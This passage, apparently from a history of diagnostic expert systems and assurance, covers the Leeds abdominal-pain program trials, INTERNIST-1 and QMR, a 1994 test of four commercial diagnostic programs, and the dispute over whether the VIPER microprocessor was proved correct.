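The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, and the senior clinicians did so in 27. In practice, six people with appendicitis waited more than eight hours for a decision to operate, and more than twenty others had an operation they did not need.

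If anything, the comparison put the program at a disadvantage. A senior clinician often saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted as errors ten cases that the program could not have got right. In eight of them, the patient had a condition outside the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and in the other two the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter.

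But the trial took place in the developers' own hospital, where the doctors used the developers' definitions and the patients resembled those in the table. No surgeon saw the program's output, so the trial could not show whether using it would help anybody.

A longer Leeds series of 552 patients, which closed in August 1972, gave similar scores of 91.5% for the program and 81.2% for the senior clinicians. The clinicians improved markedly during that trial. The share of inflamed appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and needless operations dropped sharply. Both figures moved back towards their old levels after the trial ended, so the doctors had evidently not acquired a lasting skill. Something about taking part in the trial had helped them, possibly the computer, the form or the attention.

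### Eight hospitals

The largest test covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight English hospitals. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) compared a baseline period with a later one in which doctors had the forms and a small computer, usually a Commodore PET or an Apple IIe. The computer's table was now based on 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

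| | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices already perforated at surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.34). The other changes were large, and the trend in accuracy was much the same across hospitals. In three hospitals with the computer in the emergency department, doctors admitted 26% of patients with non-specific pain, down from 41%.

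The trial was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed to the results. Adams and colleagues checked that the mix of patients and their rate of arrival had stayed similar. Liu and colleagues objected that the hospitals had followed different protocols, which made the trial in effect eight separate studies, and they excluded it from their review of the effects on patients.

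Despite these gains, the program itself was less accurate than it had been in Leeds, where it scored 91.8%. Where doctors ran it and the final diagnosis was known, its first choice was right in 68.2% of cases, or a little over 70% after adding cases that doctors had thought too obvious to run. Patients seem to have benefited from the program's introduction even with this error rate.

### The computer, the form or the feedback

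Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, judged the computer less accurate than clinicians and lacking in "common sense". He attributed much of the improvement to the structured form and some of it to feedback on doctors' performance. He argued that future work should concentrate on those two and leave the computer aside.

A paper form could help by taking a tired junior doctor through every question and every part of the examination, and by making her commit to a diagnosis. In the baseline period, the first doctor recorded no diagnosis for 14% of patients, which Adams and colleagues counted as errors. With the system, this fell to 2%, so some of the rise in accuracy came from doctors writing down an answer where they had previously left a blank.

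To separate the effects, Adams and colleagues had divided 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into groups that all used the form, with or without the computer and with or without feedback on their own results. With the form alone, the first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With the computer added, it reached 64.8%, and where doctors also had feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68%. In the statistical analysis, the form and the computer contributed about equally to the improvement, which is a larger role for the computer than Sutton allowed.

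Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992), in *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, analysed 5,193 patients at a single hospital. They located the main benefit in the accurate early diagnosis of non-specific pain. Liu and colleagues recalculated their results:

| Doctors' aids | Patients | Appendicitis cases the doctor recognised | Patients admitted | Needless operations, as a share of all patients |
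|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% | 1.9% |
| Form | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% | 1.5% |
| Form and program | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% | 1.2% |
| Form, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% | 1.2% |

Liu and colleagues were probably wrong to treat this as a randomised trial of all four groups, the only one they found. In the 1986 trial, Whipps Cross, the London hospital where Wellwood worked, contributed 1,611 patients in the baseline period and 3,583 in the test period. The table has 1,610 patients whose doctors had no aid and 3,583 whose doctors had some, and these are almost certainly the same people. If so, the unaided doctors worked in the earlier period, the first row is another before-and-after comparison, and the table does not independently confirm the 1986 results.

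The other three rows are still relevant to the dispute. Adding the program to the form raised recognition of appendicitis by five or six percentage points and left admissions unchanged. Admissions fell further only among doctors who also had feedback. The differences in unnecessary operations and perforations were small enough to be due to chance.

These figures may understate what the program could do, because doctors who had it saw its output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of eligible cases. Even so, the evidence is stronger for the form than for the computer's advice, and the form was far cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective, though that estimate depends heavily on their assumptions.

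### What happened away from Leeds

Liu and colleagues also collected tests of how well the Leeds program could detect appendicitis without a doctor. The table compares the Leeds trial with three later tests elsewhere.

| Place and year of publication | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1972 | 302 | 99% | 96% |
| Norway, 1987 | 77 | 72% | 53% |
| London, 1992 | 1,985 | 63% | 95% |
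| Germany, 1993 | 1,254 | 53% | 90% |

The Norwegian test included only 18 people with appendicitis, so its figures are rough. The London and German tests were much larger, and the program missed more than a third of the appendicitis cases in both.

In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested a related program, also based on Bayes' theorem, on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. That conclusion goes further than his data, which compare the program with doctors but do not measure how doctors perform with its help.

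One likely cause of the decline is a different mix of patients. Appendicitis made up 28% of the cases in the 1971 trial and 6% of those at Whipps Cross. In the invented example, the patient with all three symptoms had an 80% chance of appendicitis. If only 6% of the patients at another hospital have appendicitis and the rest have non-specific pain, she would have a 28% chance there. A program that still used the old table would report 89%. Entering the local rate of 6% would correct most of this error, but symptom frequencies may differ too, especially if the doctors are more junior or understand "tenderness" differently.

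The formula probably mattered less. Rogers and colleagues reviewed 58 diagnostic systems, 60% of which used Bayes' theorem. When researchers ran several methods on the same patients, accuracy usually differed by only a few points. Accuracy with Bayes' theorem ranged from 57% to 100% across different diseases and patients.

Liu and colleagues compared 30 tests of diagnostic aids for abdominal pain. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was about eight times as high in tests at the site where the tool was built as in tests elsewhere. It was about three times as high when developers tested their own tool as when others did. Older studies also reported better results. These three effects may overlap, since the early Leeds trials were both local and run by the developers.

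The 1971 trial, however well de Dombal's team had run it, therefore gave other hospitals little reason to rely on the program. They could have obtained better evidence cheaply by running the program alongside their own doctors for a few months, as Leeds did, without showing the doctors its diagnoses.

Many hospitals that tried the system gave it up. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987 and only two were still using it routinely a year later. At one of the eight hospitals in the 1986 trial, use fell from 64% of cases to 10% as interest faded. At Whipps Cross, the computer took about five minutes per patient, and doctors skipped it when they were overworked or thought the case was easy.

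### Why the surgeon still decided

The Leeds team insisted in 1972 that they had not created "computer diagnosis". They compared the program to a stethoscope. A clinician uses it to hear better and may disregard it when it conflicts with everything else she knows about the patient. She alone decided on treatment. The team had good reasons for this, even though the program's diagnoses had just proved twelve percentage points more accurate than the senior clinicians'.

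The program could choose only among the conditions in its table. The eight patients in the 1971 trial with unlisted conditions all needed urgent surgery, and one had a perforated bowel cancer. Someone also had to decide which patients the program should assess. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) studied 1,537 patients in Leeds for *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* and had to exclude 341 because the pain had lasted more than a week, came from another identifiable condition or had gone by the time the patient arrived.

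A probability is also not enough to decide what to do. A 30% chance of appendicitis might justify an operation in one patient and a night's observation in another, depending on how ill each is and how dangerous surgery would be. Rogers and colleagues noted that most diagnostic programs treated all mistakes as equally serious. The program also calculated only from the findings someone had entered, but a patient's condition could change overnight, and the surgeon could examine the patient again in the morning.

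Results from other hospitals gave a reason for leaving decisions to doctors that nobody in Leeds could have known in 1972. A hospital that let the program decide because of its 92% accuracy in Leeds would have been relying on accuracy closer to 68%. Adams and colleagues called the system "no substitute for consultant opinion" and thought that doctors had used it responsibly, but they did not test this by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice, as later experimenters did. In their study, consultation and further tests corrected 27% of the first doctors' wrong diagnoses in the baseline period and 37% with the system in place, so most of those errors went uncorrected in both periods.

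## INTERNIST-1: a program its developers judged unfit for clinical use

The Leeds program could choose among only seven explanations for abdominal pain. During the 1970s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh tried to cover all of internal medicine in a single program, INTERNIST-1. Internal medicine deals with adult diseases that do not need surgery.

Jack Myers, the physician behind INTERNIST-1, had chaired Pittsburgh's department of medicine for fifteen years. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he writes that he started the project because internal medicine had become too large for anyone to know all of it, and because busy doctors often knew the relevant facts but never thought of the right diagnosis, particularly when the disease was unusual.

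Myers worked through dozens of published cases with the computer scientist Harry Pople, explaining every step. Pople's first program, in 1971, reasoned from anatomy and physiology, but it was slow and often got stuck in loops. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, adds that a single finding unrelated to the patient's disease could stop it from reaching an answer. By 1973, when Randolph Miller joined the project as a medical student, the group was turning to a much simpler method that awarded points.

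### Disease profiles and their three numbers

The knowledge base consisted of disease profiles, each listing the findings doctors had reported in patients with that disease. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 possible findings, the product of 15 person-years of work. A volunteer, often a medical student, read 50 to 250 journal articles to compile each profile. Myers included a finding only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had seen themselves. He also refused to adjust profiles just to make the program succeed on a test case.

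The program used three ratings:

- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests this disease. A 5 means that the finding is decisive evidence for it.
- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- Import, from 1 to 5, is how badly the finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. A massively enlarged spleen scores 5 and loss of appetite scores 1.

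Evoking strength and frequency can differ widely. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 but an evoking strength of 0. Most patients with the disease have a fever, but so many other illnesses cause fever that it is weak evidence for this one.

Miller and colleagues stressed that the ratings were judgements, because the medical literature seldom contained exact figures. The program converted them into points as follows:

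| Rating | Evoking strength, if the patient has the finding and the profile lists it | Frequency, if the profile lists the finding but the patient lacks it | Import, if the patient has the finding but the profile does not list it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The scales rise steeply, so one decisive finding is worth as many points as twenty weak ones.

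### Scoring two liver diseases by hand

Suppose a man who has drunk heavily for years comes to hospital with jaundice, no appetite and spider angiomata (small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin), but no fever. The ratings below for alcoholic hepatitis come from the published profile. The ratings for viral hepatitis and all the imports are invented, and the example leaves out the man's age and sex.

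| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Viral hepatitis |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | strength 1: +4 | strength 2: +10 |
| Long-term alcoholism | strength 2: +10 | not listed, import 2: −6 |
| Spider angiomata | strength 2: +10 | not listed, import 3: −10 |
| Loss of appetite | strength 0: +1 | strength 0: +1 |
| No fever | frequency 4: −15 | frequency 3: −7 |
| Total | 10 | −12 |

Alcoholic hepatitis leads viral hepatitis by 22 points, but the lead matters only if the two diseases compete. A patient can have both a liver disease and gout, for example, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. Here, alcoholic hepatitis explains all four findings and viral hepatitis explains two of them, so they compete.

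If the man also had a swollen, painful big toe, gout would explain the toe but not the jaundice, and alcoholic hepatitis the reverse, so the program would set gout aside as a possible second illness. Both liver diseases would lose the same number of points for the toe, and the gap between them would stay at 22. This simple rule largely solved the problem of unrelated findings, which the first program could not handle.

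### The 90-point lead

INTERNIST-1 concluded a diagnosis when that diagnosis scored at least 90 points more than its nearest competitor. The developers chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a decisive finding. When the lead was smaller, the program asked the user for more findings. If two to four diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked about findings likely to separate their scores. If five or more were that close, it asked about findings that most patients with those diseases have, so that negative answers would eliminate some of the diseases. If the nearest competitor was 46 to 89 points behind, it asked about findings that would confirm the leader.

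The program went through the patient's history and examination before expensive or risky tests. Suppose that the man has a liver biopsy, which shows Mallory bodies, clumps of protein inside the liver cells. Their evoking strength for alcoholic hepatitis is 3, which adds 20 points. If the profile for viral hepatitis does not list them and their import is 4, viral hepatitis loses 20 points, and alcoholic hepatitis's lead grows to 62. A particular pattern of white blood cells in the biopsy, also of strength 3, could add another 40 in the same way. The lead would then be 102, and the program would conclude that the man has alcoholic hepatitis.

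The program then removed every finding that the diagnosis explained and started again on the rest. Diseases linked to the one it had just concluded received a bonus of up to 100 points, more than the lead needed for a conclusion. If the program ran out of useful questions without a clear winner, it normally displayed the remaining candidates in order without choosing one. It could not withdraw a conclusion, even if later answers contradicted it.

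Miller and colleagues published one consultation, about a woman over 55 with jaundice and a swollen abdomen. The user typed in 50 findings she had and 15 she did not, using the program's own vocabulary. INTERNIST-1 narrowed the possibilities to two liver diseases and concluded chronic active hepatitis. It then concluded that the liver disease had caused the fluid in her abdomen, and finally that she had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that liver failure can cause. It had no useful questions left to ask about this last diagnosis, and it relaxed its criteria because the diagnosis was already close to the threshold.

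### Nineteen cases from 1969

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly printed difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each, an expert discussant received the patient's record and argued for a diagnosis before a pathologist revealed the answer. The Pittsburgh group had already used many of these cases to improve INTERNIST-1, so they tested it on cases from 1969, a year they had never used.

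The developers read the final diagnoses of the first 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. They had expected to exclude many cases because they estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case has three major diagnoses, the chance that the program covers all three is at best 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%.

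The program received only the findings given to the discussant, and the team did not change the knowledge base during the test. A diagnosis counted as tentative if it was first on an unresolved list. The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
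| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made, definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnoses made, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found 58% of the major diagnoses, compared with 65% for the clinicians who had treated the patients and 81% for the discussants. The program found only three fewer than the clinicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the discussants' lead. However, the program named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have. In 11 of the 18 cases where it missed a diagnosis, the clinicians, the discussant or both had missed it too.

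Several features of the test favoured the program. The selection of cases guaranteed that every correct diagnosis was in its knowledge base, whereas the doctors had to consider every disease in medicine. The doctors also had only the knowledge of 1969, while the program's disease profiles could draw on another decade of research. The project members who chose the cases had read the final diagnoses, which may have influenced how the team translated the records into the program's vocabulary. Miller and colleagues wanted a rough estimate of the program's ability and a list of its faults, and did not present the results as proof that it was ready.

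### Why it failed

They sorted the program's errors into eight kinds, four due to the knowledge base and four to the program that applied it.

| Kind of error | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base: missing entries | If a profile omits a finding, a patient who has it loses points for the correct disease |
| Knowledge base: incorrect entries | A rating is too high or too low |
| Knowledge base: no anatomical detail | In one case the pancreas was pressing on the stomach, but the program attributed the pressure to the liver and concluded liver cancer |
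| Knowledge base: no degrees of severity | The program cannot allow for how low a patient's potassium is |
| Program: no reasoning about time | Pain followed by fever looks the same as fever followed by pain |
| Program: faulty scoring | Two findings with a single cause can both earn points |
| Program: no overall view | The program considers one group of competing diseases at a time |
| Program: finding attributed to the wrong cause | The program stops looking for the real cause |

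Wrong attribution was the worst of these and occurred six times. In Case 17 of 1969, for example, the patient had low potassium in the blood, and INTERNIST-1 diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy. The disease's profile listed low potassium because it can help bring on the condition, but the profile did not distinguish between things that make a disease more likely and things that the disease causes. So after making the diagnosis, the program marked the low potassium as explained and removed it from the scoring.

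A doctor who understood the connection would have reasoned the other way round, that the low potassium may have helped cause the encephalopathy. Something else must then have caused the low potassium, and that cause may need its own treatment. INTERNIST-1 never looked for that cause, and a later answer could not have corrected the mistake because the program could not reopen a conclusion.

To fix this, the developers proposed inserting intermediate states between diseases and findings, so that a disease could explain a finding only if the state that causes the finding was present. More careful ratings would not have solved the problem. An intermediate state would also have stopped the program from awarding points separately for bilirubin in the blood and in the urine, which usually occur together. The Leeds program had the same weakness with nausea and vomiting.

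Pople pursued these ideas in a successor called CADUCEUS. Myers soon found the new profiles took far too much work, partly because published reports varied widely in how they described a disease's course and severity. According to Miller, Myers remarked that he had already given the project a person-decade and did not have a person-century left.

### What the developers disclosed

Miller and colleagues wrote in a leading medical journal that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. They called for a prospective trial, following new patients from the start, to compare it with doctors on accuracy, cost and danger to the patient. They reported what share of internal medicine the program covered and said that it could not reason about anatomy or time. They also identified some of its failures by case number so that readers could look up the patients.

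This is close to what Bundy and Clutterbuck would three years later ask companies to provide, a description of a product's scope, reliability and known bugs. It is all the more impressive because a less scrupulous group could have reported the same numbers as a success, emphasizing that the program came within three diagnoses of the doctors at a famous hospital and putting the 23 excluded cases in a footnote.

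The developers also risked relatively little by being candid. Public grants paid for the work, and they had no customers to lose. The faults they listed were a good argument for funding CADUCEUS. A company selling advice to hospitals has stronger reasons to keep quiet about its product's faults, and IBM later disclosed less about Watson for Oncology.

Even with full disclosure, a doctor who reads that the program covers 70–75% of major diagnoses does not know whether it covers her patient's disease. Van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, pointed out that if a disease is absent from the program's list, the user cannot readily tell whether the program rejected it or could never have considered it. A doctor who knows enough to check that the knowledge base covers her patient's problem may not need much help defining that problem, and it is unclear how far the program can help a doctor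 who does not.

The 1982 test did not show how INTERNIST-1 would handle a disease missing from its knowledge base, because it excluded every case with a major diagnosis of that kind. Van Ginneken wrote that a test has to be fair to the user as well as to the system. The program's scoring method suggests that it could have gone wrong in the excluded cases. It took no account of a diagnosis's absolute score and concluded the diagnosis at once if nothing competed with it, so it could have settled on a poorly supported disease when the correct one was missing.

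She also observed that nobody calls a textbook dangerous because it does not list the diseases it leaves out. A reader who looks up a disease and does not find it knows that the book cannot help. A diagnostic program starts from the patient's findings and always produces some list of diagnoses, so the user cannot tell that a disease is missing from its knowledge base. Letting doctors search the knowledge base as they would a book would partly solve this problem, and the Pittsburgh group's next program allowed such searches.

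### The "Greek Oracle" and Quick Medical Reference

INTERNIST-1 was also impractical. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, much of it spent translating the patient's record into the exact terms the program accepted. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run the program. While Pople worked on CADUCEUS, Miller and Myers kept the existing knowledge base and moved it to a personal computer. A doctor, Fred Masarie, joined them, and from the mid-1980s they developed this version as Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

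When the developers moved to a different machine, they also changed their minds about what such a program was for. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers, themselves included, had adopted an over-ambitious model of diagnostic support, which helped to explain why so few doctors used their programs. In the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor brings a case to the machine, answers its questions and waits for its verdict. In *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN around a long series of questions, agreed with their two main objections, that the model wasted the doctor's skill as an observer and that it gave her too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

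Miller later argued that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. A doctor may be stuck on one step, such as choosing the next test or thinking of a rare disease, and a program that takes over the whole diagnosis makes her repeat steps she could do herself. In 1990 Miller also defended the physician's role on philosophical grounds, but this argument is practical. It would hold even if programs were somewhat better than doctors at the complete task, as long as doctors noticed things about the patient that nobody had entered into the program.

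QMR therefore offered a set of tools. A doctor could use it as an electronic textbook and ask for the most common findings in a disease, or for the diseases that most resemble gout. She could enter a few findings and get possible explanations within seconds. Fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia produced 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining ranked first. She could also name the diagnosis she suspected and have the program list the findings it explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the findings worth checking next. QMR could still run a complete consultation in the style of INTERNIST-1.

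Some of these tools addressed limits that the 1982 article had disclosed. Van Ginneken reports that QMR distinguished causes from predisposing factors and let the user keep considering a finding after a diagnosis had supposedly explained it. In the potassium case, a doctor could have done this and searched for another cause, but only if she doubted the explanation. She could also browse the list of diseases to see whether the program covered the one she suspected. Myers acknowledged that QMR still did not handle time satisfactorily.

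Giving doctors control also meant they had to learn what the program could do. The group gave free copies to physicians who attended tutorials at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. Many expected functions QMR did not have and were unaware of those it did. Even very capable doctors could not use it productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. They had to work on their own problems with it and get individual help from an experienced user.

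In 1990 Masarie left the university to found a company that sold QMR, and First Databank, a Hearst subsidiary, bought the company a year or two later. QMR had several hundred physician subscribers at its height, according to the medical news site HCPLive, but competing programs came to cover more diseases. Miller suspected that sales faltered because buyers received too little training. The program was no longer on sale by 2010.

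### Four commercial programs on 105 cases

By the early 1990s doctors could buy several programs for general diagnosis, but there was little independent evidence about any of them. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered the data in each program's own vocabulary, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also made their own list for each case.

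The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses a program listed were relevant, so a doctor would have had to discard roughly two to four for each one worth considering. The programs also missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts had thought reasonable.

Yet each program also suggested, on average, about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but judged relevant when they saw them. Myers had hoped in 1970 for this kind of reminder of diseases that a doctor knows about but overlooks. The benefit is notable because these experts were specialists.

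An editorial in the same issue, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), gave the programs a grade of C. *A Follow-Up Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Umscheid and Hanson, 2011) raised the grade for such programs only to C+.

The percentages are not directly comparable with those of 1982, because the cases and the scoring were different. The later test was also less favorable to the programs. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) returned to the same 105 cases in *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems* and measured, among other things, whether each program's knowledge base contained the patient's disease. A buyer needs that information, because a program will fail on a disease missing from its knowledge base even if its reasoning is excellent.

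Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were suitable for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. The experts could do this, but less experienced doctors, who might gain more from a longer list, would probably be worse at filtering it. An irrelevant suggestion can also do harm if it leads to a biopsy.

The test also did not show whether doctors diagnosed better with the programs than without them, because it scored only the programs' lists. The 1982 evaluation had done the same. Miller came to regard this as the wrong comparison. Berner (2003), in *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, quotes the criterion Miller proposed in 1996, that the user with the system should do better at a specified task than the unaided user. This criterion follows from the rejection of the "Greek Oracle", because if the doctor is supposed to contribute half of the diagnosis,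 a test without the doctor measures only part of the system. Berner noted that researchers still disagreed in 2003 about how to apply the criterion.

It also leaves out cases in which the doctor never consults the program. QMR was not connected to the patient's record, so someone had to decide that a case was puzzling enough to type in. Van Ginneken observed that doctors who feel comfortable with a diagnosis do not look for help, even though they may be wrong. She proposed a "watchdog" that would routinely read patients' records and alert doctors only if they had overlooked a probable diagnosis or made one that conflicted with the findings. She foresaw that doctors might ignore the watchdog if it raised too many false alarms, or rely on it too much.

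## The VIPER microprocessor: what proof and testing can show

Researchers tested MYCIN, the Leeds program and INTERNIST-1 on samples of patients, so any of them could still have failed on a new patient. A mathematical proof appears to offer more, because it can cover every possible case. In the 1980s the British Ministry of Defence sought that kind of assurance for VIPER, a computer chip intended for aircraft, nuclear power stations and other places where a design fault could kill people.

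VIPER's sellers promoted it as proved correct while Avra Cohn, who had done much of the proof, was publishing reasons not to describe it that way. Some people who worked on the chip therefore knew of limits that its buyers did not. This makes the case relevant to expert systems, although VIPER itself contained no specialist knowledge and gave no advice.

Demand for such proofs was growing. In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that proof should eventually become mandatory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). Testing could not cover every combination of inputs and internal states. Installing three identical computers would not protect against a design flaw, since all three would share it.

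### Four descriptions of one chip

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a ministry laboratory in Malvern. They kept the chip simple so that a proof would be feasible. They also made it stop whenever it detected an error, such as a sum too large to store or memory that did not respond in time.

A direct proof that the whole circuit did what a programmer expected was out of reach. The team therefore described the chip at four levels and planned to link them by proof:

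- The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the chip's memory and registers (its small internal stores).
- The major-state machine breaks each instruction into steps, such as fetching it from memory.
- The block model shows the main components, such as the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them.
- The gate level gives the individual logic gates, in enough detail for a manufacturer.

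NASA commissioned a Texas firm that was developing its own formally verified microprocessor to review the result. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found that only one link in the proof was complete.

| Link | Work done | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Cullyer proved it by hand, then Cohn by computer | Complete, after Cohn corrected the description |
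| Top level to block model | Cohn worked out by computer what the block model does for each instruction | Unfinished: nobody proved that the results match the top level |
| Block model to gates | RSRE simulated the circuits with more than 6,000 test patterns | No formal proof |

Cohn worked at the University of Cambridge with HOL, a program that builds proofs out of elementary logical steps. Her proof took six months and more than a million steps, compared with three weeks for Cullyer's hand proof, and it exposed mistakes he had missed. In his description of the major-state machine, for example, the chip looked for illegal instructions by examining the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. The manufactured chips did not have this fault, because the major-state machine existed only to make the proof easier.

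The completed link was also the least informative. Both descriptions contained the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what the formula computed and would have succeeded even if VIPER could not add.

The block model did cover arithmetic, but Cohn stopped her proof at that level after several million steps. Money was limited, and nobody had yet built the library of theorems about binary strings that she needed. She gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors. At the lowest link, RSRE's simulations caught design errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But RSRE never proved that its patterns covered every case, and it had tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit only as eight separate four-bit slices.

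### The limits that Cohn published

A proof of this kind connects one written description to another. Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, pointed out that logic cannot establish that a description matches the designer's intention or the chip itself, because the intention is a thought and the chip is a physical object.

She had an example from her own work. RSRE had supplied the block model partly as a diagram. When she first translated the diagram into logic, she swapped the names of two lines. HOL accepted the faulty version, and she derived plausible results from it. She noticed the mistake only later, while looking through the description unsystematically.

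Cohn also had to assume in the proof that no operator would reset the chip and that the memory would never fail to respond, because the top-level specification did not cover either event. Stopping when the memory failed was one of the features meant to make VIPER safe, but a chip could have satisfied every proof that anyone attempted and still have kept running after such a failure.

Brock and Hunt also found a gap in the arithmetic. The top level described addition as an operation on strings of binary digits, without defining which numbers the strings represented. A programmer could not have used this description to prove that a program adding −3 and 5 would produce 2.

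Cohn suspected that correctness in this abstract sense was still a minor part of a real system's reliability compared with its operators' training and the condition of its mechanical parts. She wanted research on proof to continue, but she objected to advertisements promising "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. She warned that readers who thought such claims ruled out design failure might cause a catastrophe.

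### The lawsuit

In her report on the block model, finished in May 1988, Cohn cautioned against careless use of the word "verification". RSRE received the report, but the firms selling and using VIPER apparently did not. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* article in which Charter Technologies, a small firm licensed to exploit the technology, said nobody had shown it Cohn's findings until mid-1989. By July 1990, Marconi, which was making prototype chips, had seen neither her report nor the NASA review. Teknis, an Australian company, had by then spent 18 months building a railway signalling system around VIPER, and threatened to sue Charter and the ministry.

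Charter sued first, accusing the ministry of negligent misrepresentation in a writ issued in January 1991. The ministry denied the claim. According to an article from *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), the ministry required Charter to put up £75,000 towards its legal costs in case the firm lost. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the case, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

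Later that month a defence minister, Kenneth Carlisle, told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in its design, and that it was the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work. He also said that the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991). Three years earlier, another minister had expected it to be used in critical equipment from the early 1990s.

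Carlisle was right that the absence of known errors matters for safety. But other chips could also be well tested, and the proof set VIPER apart. Cullyer conceded the point privately, and MacKenzie reports that he repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft of the NASA review.

After Charter dropped its case, Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended the word "proof" on different grounds. He argued that most published mathematics is informal, so if only fully formal arguments count as proof, most of mathematics is unproven. This may excuse the informal steps in VIPER's proof, but not the unfinished ones. In a standard for safety-critical software issued in April 1991, the ministry had already distinguished "Formal Proof" from "Rigorous Argument", the kind found in a scientific paper, and it preferred formal proof.

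VIPER was slow, and potential buyers preferred established chips even though those had known bugs. That preference made some sense, because engineers can work around a known bug. These factors probably hurt VIPER's sales more than the dispute did.

### Can anyone prove a program correct?

Computer scientists had been arguing about proof for a decade before VIPER went on sale. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proofs of programs could never inspire as much confidence as mathematical proofs. They said that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, restated it in their own terms, generalised it and used it elsewhere. This process catches mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the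 flaw.

De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would read a program's proof because it would be too tedious. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof. Programs also change constantly, and a proof about one version may not apply to another that differs by a single line. Finally, somebody has to translate people's informal needs into a formal program, and that step cannot itself be formal.

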